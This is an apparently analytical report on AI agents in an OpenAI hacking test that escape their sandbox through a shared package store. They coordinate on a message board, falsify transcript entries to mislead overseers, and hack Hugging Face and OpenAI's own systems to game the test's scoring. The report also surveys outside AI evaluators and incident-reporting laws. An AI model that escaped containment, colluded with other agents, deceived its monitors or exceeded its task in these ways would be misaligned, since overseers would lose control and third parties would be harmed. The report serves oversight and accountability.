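On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's employees had to decide whether to stop a test of the company's models after a security tool detected suspicious activity in it. They let the test continue. Two weeks later, AI agents in a new run of the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, writing and running computer commands.

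OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a report on 26 August. OpenAI described the events from the spring onwards and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrated on what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

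### The test and its isolation

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, which proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses to restrict what its commercial products do.

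About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, without direct access to the internet. The agent could install software only through an internal package store. But all the agents used the same store, which gave them a point of contact, and the store could fetch material from outside.

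Many of the tasks were also impossible, which left a persistent agent with little to try except cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs could not be hacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among these 198.

### Warnings before the break-in

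OpenAI's investigators later traced the trouble to training runs in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in the package store. By 26 May, some agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the notes. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whether the team alerted anyone.

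On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents had turned the store into a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents kept their access for another week, until they overloaded and crashed the store on 4 July.

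This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken control. They shut the store down on 5 July, brought a rebuilt version online the next day and blocked the weaknesses they had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although the responders had identified it on 27 June.

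Testing resumed on 7 July. Neither report mentions anyone independently checking whether agents could escape from the rebuilt system. Agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest ones that Wijk and colleagues studied had started work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another work and agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing an action. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

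Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags and could have passed the test by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for ways to deceive that check. Many hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked.

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed online. The next day, agents exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to get inside. About 700 agents took part. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, gained administrator-level control of parts of its infrastructure and copied private code. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Most of the attacking agents had already stopped by then, because a large number of agents stopped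 running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why this happened.

The agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. At least one refused to take part for that reason. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand joined in. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

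### The events of 19 July

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not known its agents were carrying out the attack.

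OpenAI found out because agents were also attacking its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research computers. That day, agents broke out of their restricted environment and took control of one of the machines running it. In a separate run, copies of a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and took over parts of the system that ran the test. They also created connections that could have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says that customer data was unaffected and that these events did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

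Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. All the agent actions that OpenAI's timeline lists for that day took place between the alert and 17:37. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

In its statement the next day, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity on its own computers, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping that attack, but it did not mention the alert of 27 June or the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over the package store.

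### Who approved the test and who knew

Neither of the two reports names the person who approved the test. Wijk and colleagues write only that OpenAI "gave approval" to restart on 7 July, and OpenAI writes only that the work "resumed". Neither report explains what evidence the approver had seen, or whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee had considered the test in advance. In OpenAI's account, both bodies became involved only after the break-in.

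No published document shows that a written stopping rule applied. The on-call staff considered stopping the June run, but nothing in either report suggests that they had to once agents had broken through a security boundary. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate, who may pause or end a test, and who may approve a restart. In this respect, OpenAI seems to have been closer to Biotrial in Rennes than to Penn's team, which had a clear rule.

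It is somewhat clearer who knew what. Before the break-in, the on-call staff and the incident responders knew that agents had misused the package store. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the store's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. OpenAI mentions no other outsider it told before 20 July. Executives received regular reports once the full response began, but OpenAI does not say whether any had heard about the June alert.

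OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Hindsight matters here because OpenAI pieced together much of what happened in May only after the attack. It is a weaker excuse for the restart, because by then the company knew that agents in the same test had seized administrator control.

### What METR was shown

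Shortly before the investigation, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers examine the worst ones. It wanted those researchers to ask what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

On 29 July, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine how training had led to the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The scope also excluded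 OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own computers. Nearly all the material came from 7 July or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the restart.

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They first received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

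OpenAI then gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. By the end of their third visit, after six days on site, they had about 1,300, which they estimated covered just over 90% of the activity on the board. They had also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. If they had published after the first visit, they would have based their conclusions on less than a third of the evidence.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could no longer use it either. There was too much text for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often described the agents' conduct too charitably. The investigators found no sign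 that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had marked it. METR took no payment, though it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 for the analysis. The investigators also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, but they stood by their findings.

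Readers of a forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, disagreed about the value of the arrangement. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse METR access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the first data proved inadequate. Both points are fair. OpenAI was generous with transcripts, but it could have stopped after the first 285. METR could then only have warned readers that most of the evidence was missing.

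### What METR found that OpenAI had not said

OpenAI first told the public that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions, and it repeated this explanation in August. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents focused more on how the test was scored. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scoring system, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and the two aims overlapped. But the distinction matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers more carefully would not deter an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer.

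The most worrying discovery was that agents had found a way to make the transcripts show one command when they had actually run another. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries of this kind. The investigators learned of this only on their third visit. All the examples they found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, seems to contradict this. It says that none of the attempts the company observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two teams may have been describing different records. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the discrepancy, and OpenAI did not explain it. An outside reviewer of a future test would need to know which records the agents can alter.

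The outside report also gives the numbers of agents on the message board and in the attack, which OpenAI's report leaves out. But almost everything the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. No outsider has published an independent check of why its staff let the June run continue.

### Which reviewer would have caught it

The table applies the four powers from the Gelsinger case (paper review, data access, inspection and stopping power) to the main points where someone could have intervened.

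| Point | Power needed | Who had it | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Paper review | OpenAI; no known outside reviewer | Uncertain, because the reviewer would have had to recognise the package store as a way out |
| Alert of 27 June | Data access and stopping power | OpenAI's staff | Nearly certain to end that run; might not have prevented the next one |
| Restart on 7 July | Inspection and stopping power | OpenAI | Likely, if the reviewer had required proof of isolation |
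| Agents' activity, 8–11 July | Live data access and stopping power | OpenAI, but nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning | Very likely to prevent the break-in |
| Attack on OpenAI, 19 July | Live data access and stopping power | OpenAI | Very likely to limit the damage if used at once |
| Incomplete public account | Data access | METR, for part of the events | Certain to add important facts, but only afterwards |

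A careful reader of the plan could have asked whether every task was solvable and whether the agents had to run without instructions to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that restoring its usual product setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. But the plan would have described the environment as isolated, and a reviewer who had only the plan might well have accepted that.

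The restart was the best opportunity for a reviewer to intervene. OpenAI had just rebuilt the package store after agents took it over, so a reviewer would have had good reason to demand a test of the new version. An inspector might have missed the next flaw, which even the software's maker did not know about, but the reviewer could have refused to let the evaluation resume while agents still had access to the store. OpenAI removed the store from the research environment after the break-in. Like halting the OTC trial, cutting off access did not require predicting exactly what would go wrong.

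Once the agents were running, only someone watching them live could have helped. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received the June alert had decided not to act.

The FDA, an outside body, had the liver results and the power to stop the Gelsinger trial, but no outsider is known to have held any of the four powers over OpenAI's test before the break-in. The decisions were otherwise similar, since in both cases people with the authority to stop had seen a serious warning and judged that the work could go on.

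Almost 15 months passed between the first Grade III liver injury and Gelsinger's infusion, but the agents broke into Hugging Face only 14 days after the June alert and four days after the restart. A committee that met every few months would have missed the whole episode.

Like the FDA's inspectors at Penn, METR began its investigation after the harm, though it started much sooner, 16 days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. The FDA could demand records and halt trials, whereas METR needed an invitation and could not have stopped anything. The FDA's inspectors also asked whether the researchers had followed their own rules, but METR's terms excluded the equivalent question about OpenAI.

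### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His allegations remain untested in court.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance under state law and that its promises about safety are deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta called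 the attack on Hugging Face one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He added that OpenAI took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office.

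Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Penn's spokesperson had used almost the opposite words about Gelsinger's death. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would work together against Hugging Face to fool a check that did not exist. But after 5 July, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents in this test would try to break out again, and that was enough to justify keeping the test closed.

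The lawsuit could fill some gaps in the record, because the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents. These might show who approved the restart and what that person knew. If the parties settle first, as Penn and Gelsinger's family did, the public may never learn these details.

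## What outside evaluators of AI can see, publish and stop

METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI invited it. Most outside review of advanced AI models works the same way. The company picks the evaluators, decides what they see and can usually keep some of it out of their reports.

Four bodies do much of the outside evaluation of AI. METR and Apollo Research are private organisations that study whether AI agents might deceive people or escape their control. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that also test whether a model's safeguards can withstand people who want to misuse it. All four can give advice that a company would be embarrassed to ignore, but none is known to have the power to delay a test or a release.

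### METR's access since 2025

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's full written reasoning, and METR used AI to search it for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), deliberate underperformance seemed unlikely, although the search found many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether the test results could be misleading.

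METR evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed its report, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later said the published version left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. Sato said the cuts had not changed METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought this kind of review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

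That autumn, METR got more access when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. METR received the unredacted text, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2025) found the evidence reasonably complete and the redactions in the public version justified on balance. When Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it answered more than two dozen questions from METR (2026). The public version lacked five passages that METR had read, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

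METR then tried the same approach on several companies at once. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, as described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the rest. The companies saw a draft a week before publication. They could also withdraw without a public announcement, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and dropped out.

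In October 2026, METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Six of them received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) called this "employee-like access" and said METR would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

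METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

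Over about a year, METR had gained much better access to Anthropic, but readers could check less of what it found. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had warned against this kind of outcome six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. Otherwise it is hard to tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She thought the Hugging Face report came fairly close to that standard.

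The public still learned something from the November assessment that it could not have learned from Anthropic. Anthropic's public risk report for August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on a doubling in the rate of progress. Penn's IRB had only Wilson's letters, so it could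 not have compared a summary with the document behind it.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what evaluators hold and publish. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But a leak from METR's computers is a different danger from publication of its findings, so better security at METR would not settle how much Anthropic should let it publish.

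### Apollo Research and the government institutes

Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model may already have done harm inside the company. Much of the risk depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn from the model alone. And a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

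In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had tested an early version and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, in which it thought the problem was largely fixed. Apollo's warning was useful because it came while Anthropic could still change the model. Apollo was less successful in early 2026, when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the preliminary results provided little evidence about its alignment.

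By September 2026, Apollo was taking steps to place its own evaluators inside companies. It also markets a monitoring product, Watcher. If AI developers buy it, Apollo will have customers among the companies it evaluates, which METR's funding rules are meant to prevent.

The two government institutes had especially close access to safeguards in 2025. In September, OpenAI reported that it had given the UK institute prototypes of its protections against biological misuse, versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. CAISI staff found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate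 the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product was already on the market.

Anthropic gave a similar account the same month. The two institutes had tested its safeguards over a long period and at several stages of development, and found a method of evading them that was so general that Anthropic restructured part of its defences. Both accounts come from the companies, which had reason to publicise reviews that ended well. Still, a working attack is easy to confirm, and engineers at both companies acted on the reports.

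Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither depends on fees from the companies. But their access in 2025 rested on voluntary agreements. Like METR, a government tester without legal authority can find a flaw and urge the company to wait.

| Evaluator | Paper review | Data access | Inspection | Stopping power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes, including unredacted risk reports | Yes, on terms each company agrees to | At Anthropic since October 2026, while Anthropic allows it | None |
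| Apollo Research | Yes | Mostly the models themselves, sometimes before the final version | Preparing for it | None; can advise against release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, including internal documents on safeguards | Models with safeguards removed, and monitors' reasoning | None known | None known |
| CAISI | Yes | Early access to some models and products | None known | None known |

### Reviews that changed something, and reviews that came late

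METR's most critical review of Anthropic appeared in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its own staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating all of it.

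METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It wrote a second review to cover the revisions it expected Anthropic to publish. It had done the same in March for the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, reviewing versions dated 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026). The miscounted survey answer was a small error, but an outsider found it within months and expected the company to correct the public record. Wilson's errors, by contrast, stayed in Penn's files until the FDA investigated.

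METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. If that evidence had shown a higher risk, customers would already have been using the model for weeks or months.

The review of Anthropic's August report took a similar amount of time. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after 15 July and five days before the securities filing in which Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold. METR's doubts may have influenced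 that decision, but Anthropic gave a different reason.

Shorter, narrower reviews have produced more immediate results. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor agents inside the company and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. An attack on a monitoring system has a clear outcome, so evaluators and companies have less to argue about than when they estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

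The Hugging Face attack showed the limits of testing models before release. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the same day that agents in OpenAI's hacking test gained administrator control of the package store. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face were copies of a different model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a review tied to releases would not have covered it. METR would have needed access to OpenAI's internal tests, which it did not have until after the attack.

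### Who pays the reviewer

METR is funded by donations and says it accepts no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. AI companies do give it large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its evaluations and its own research. The UK AI Security Institute is also a donor, so the few bodies that review AI companies are not entirely independent of one another.

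SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still lacks independence. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought the rules for financial audits would probably require METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. But the field is small, as gene therapy was in the 1990s, and a reviewer with no such ties might also know much less about the models. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic granted METR its authority and can take it away, is harder to answer.

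Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they review and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it had announced a different arrangement, in which it and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the leading developers. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding such work.

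The best experimental evidence on how payment affects reviewers comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

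The experiment covered 473 factories, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new system. Under that system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept hiring auditors as before.

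Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

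These results support the suspicion that companies that hire their own reviewers get friendlier reports. They apply most directly to paid evaluators such as consulting firms. METR takes no fees, but it relies on companies for access, and an evaluator might soften a report to keep its access as readily as to keep a contract. METR's investigators admitted that a related worry had affected how they drafted the Hugging Face report.

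The rest of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Technicians can check a measurement of the particles from a chimney by taking it again. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so two teams could disagree without either being careless. The factories also faced a regulator that could use the audits to enforce legal limits. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements also began together, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed.

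It may be most useful to borrow the simplest part, which is to have someone other than the company's management choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request an outside review of a risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report, and urged it to do so next time. Repeat checks are also feasible, at least for narrow questions. A second evaluator could try to break the same monitoring system, or reread a random sample of the transcripts the first judged harmless.

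### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. METR's reviewers have interviewed staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned such conversations.

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly explain what the information was or who had received it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

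The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

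The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee can have permission to speak to an evaluator and still disclose something he should not, so Korbak's description of his job and OpenAI's finding could both be accurate. But OpenAI alone has described the breach, and only in general terms. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presented the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, the issue that matters most for later reviews.

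Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell METR. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about their departure had already discouraged open disagreement. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. OpenAI had not ended its work with METR, which published its findings on the company's monitoring system on 22 October, nearly two weeks after the dismissals became public. An evaluator can find weaknesses in a monitoring system by attacking it, but to learn that a team had ignored an alert, it would probably need someone on that team to speak freely.

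A company could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with the evaluator in advance, and in writing, on which subjects staff may discuss. It could also promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer on those subjects. If an employee then disclosed anything else, the company could point to a rule both sides had seen.

### Proposals for stronger powers

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he co-wrote, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that rate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from audits with limited time and access to continuous verification of the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

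Such a scale would help readers tell a review of documents from an inspection, since companies can now call both independent evaluation. But an audit needs a standard to judge the company against. Cotra thinks AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus first on producing evidence. The two ideas need not conflict, because an auditor can already check whether a company monitors every test it says it monitors, even if nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of a model.

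In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed giving evaluators a permanent place inside AI companies. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to this and called on governments to require it of other leading developers. As a precedent, he cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

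Bank supervisors work for a public authority that can give the bank orders, and the bank cannot remove them if it dislikes their findings. METR's staff at Anthropic have a view of the company similar to a supervisor's, but without that authority. Evaluators in their position could have noticed the agents in OpenAI's package store in June 2026 and recommended ending the test, but the on-call staff could have overruled them.

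In November, Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to slow progress at the most advanced companies. The government could block training that was too risky, a power that METR and Apollo lack. The FDA had the same kind of power over the OTC trial and did not use it in time, so officials would also need enough staff and knowledge to use it well.

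Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Anthropic, a leading developer with billions of dollars in revenue, could afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor could. Limits on the pace of development could also protect companies that are already ahead. But the rules would apply to Anthropic's own training too, and a government that could block it might do so when that would be expensive for the company.

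People who want more regulation also criticized Amodei. Karpf (2026) had responded to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Sacks and Karpf both had reason to ask who would benefit from rules drafted by a chief executive. Congress could meet part of that objection by having a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund, as the Gujarat experiment did. It could also let evaluators publish findings without the company's consent.

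## Duties to report AI incidents and near misses

An evaluator inside an AI company who sees a model escape from a test cannot warn other companies without permission. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to report some incidents to the government, mostly those that have already done serious harm. The laws usually don't cover near misses, in which safeguards fail but nobody gets hurt.

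In an invented example set in December 2026, a large AI company is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model finds a flaw in its test environment and reaches the internet. An engineer notices and shuts it down within an hour. By then the model has read some public web pages, but it has not entered anyone else's computers, copied itself or harmed anybody.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), four kinds of event count:

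- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives the company to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

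A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

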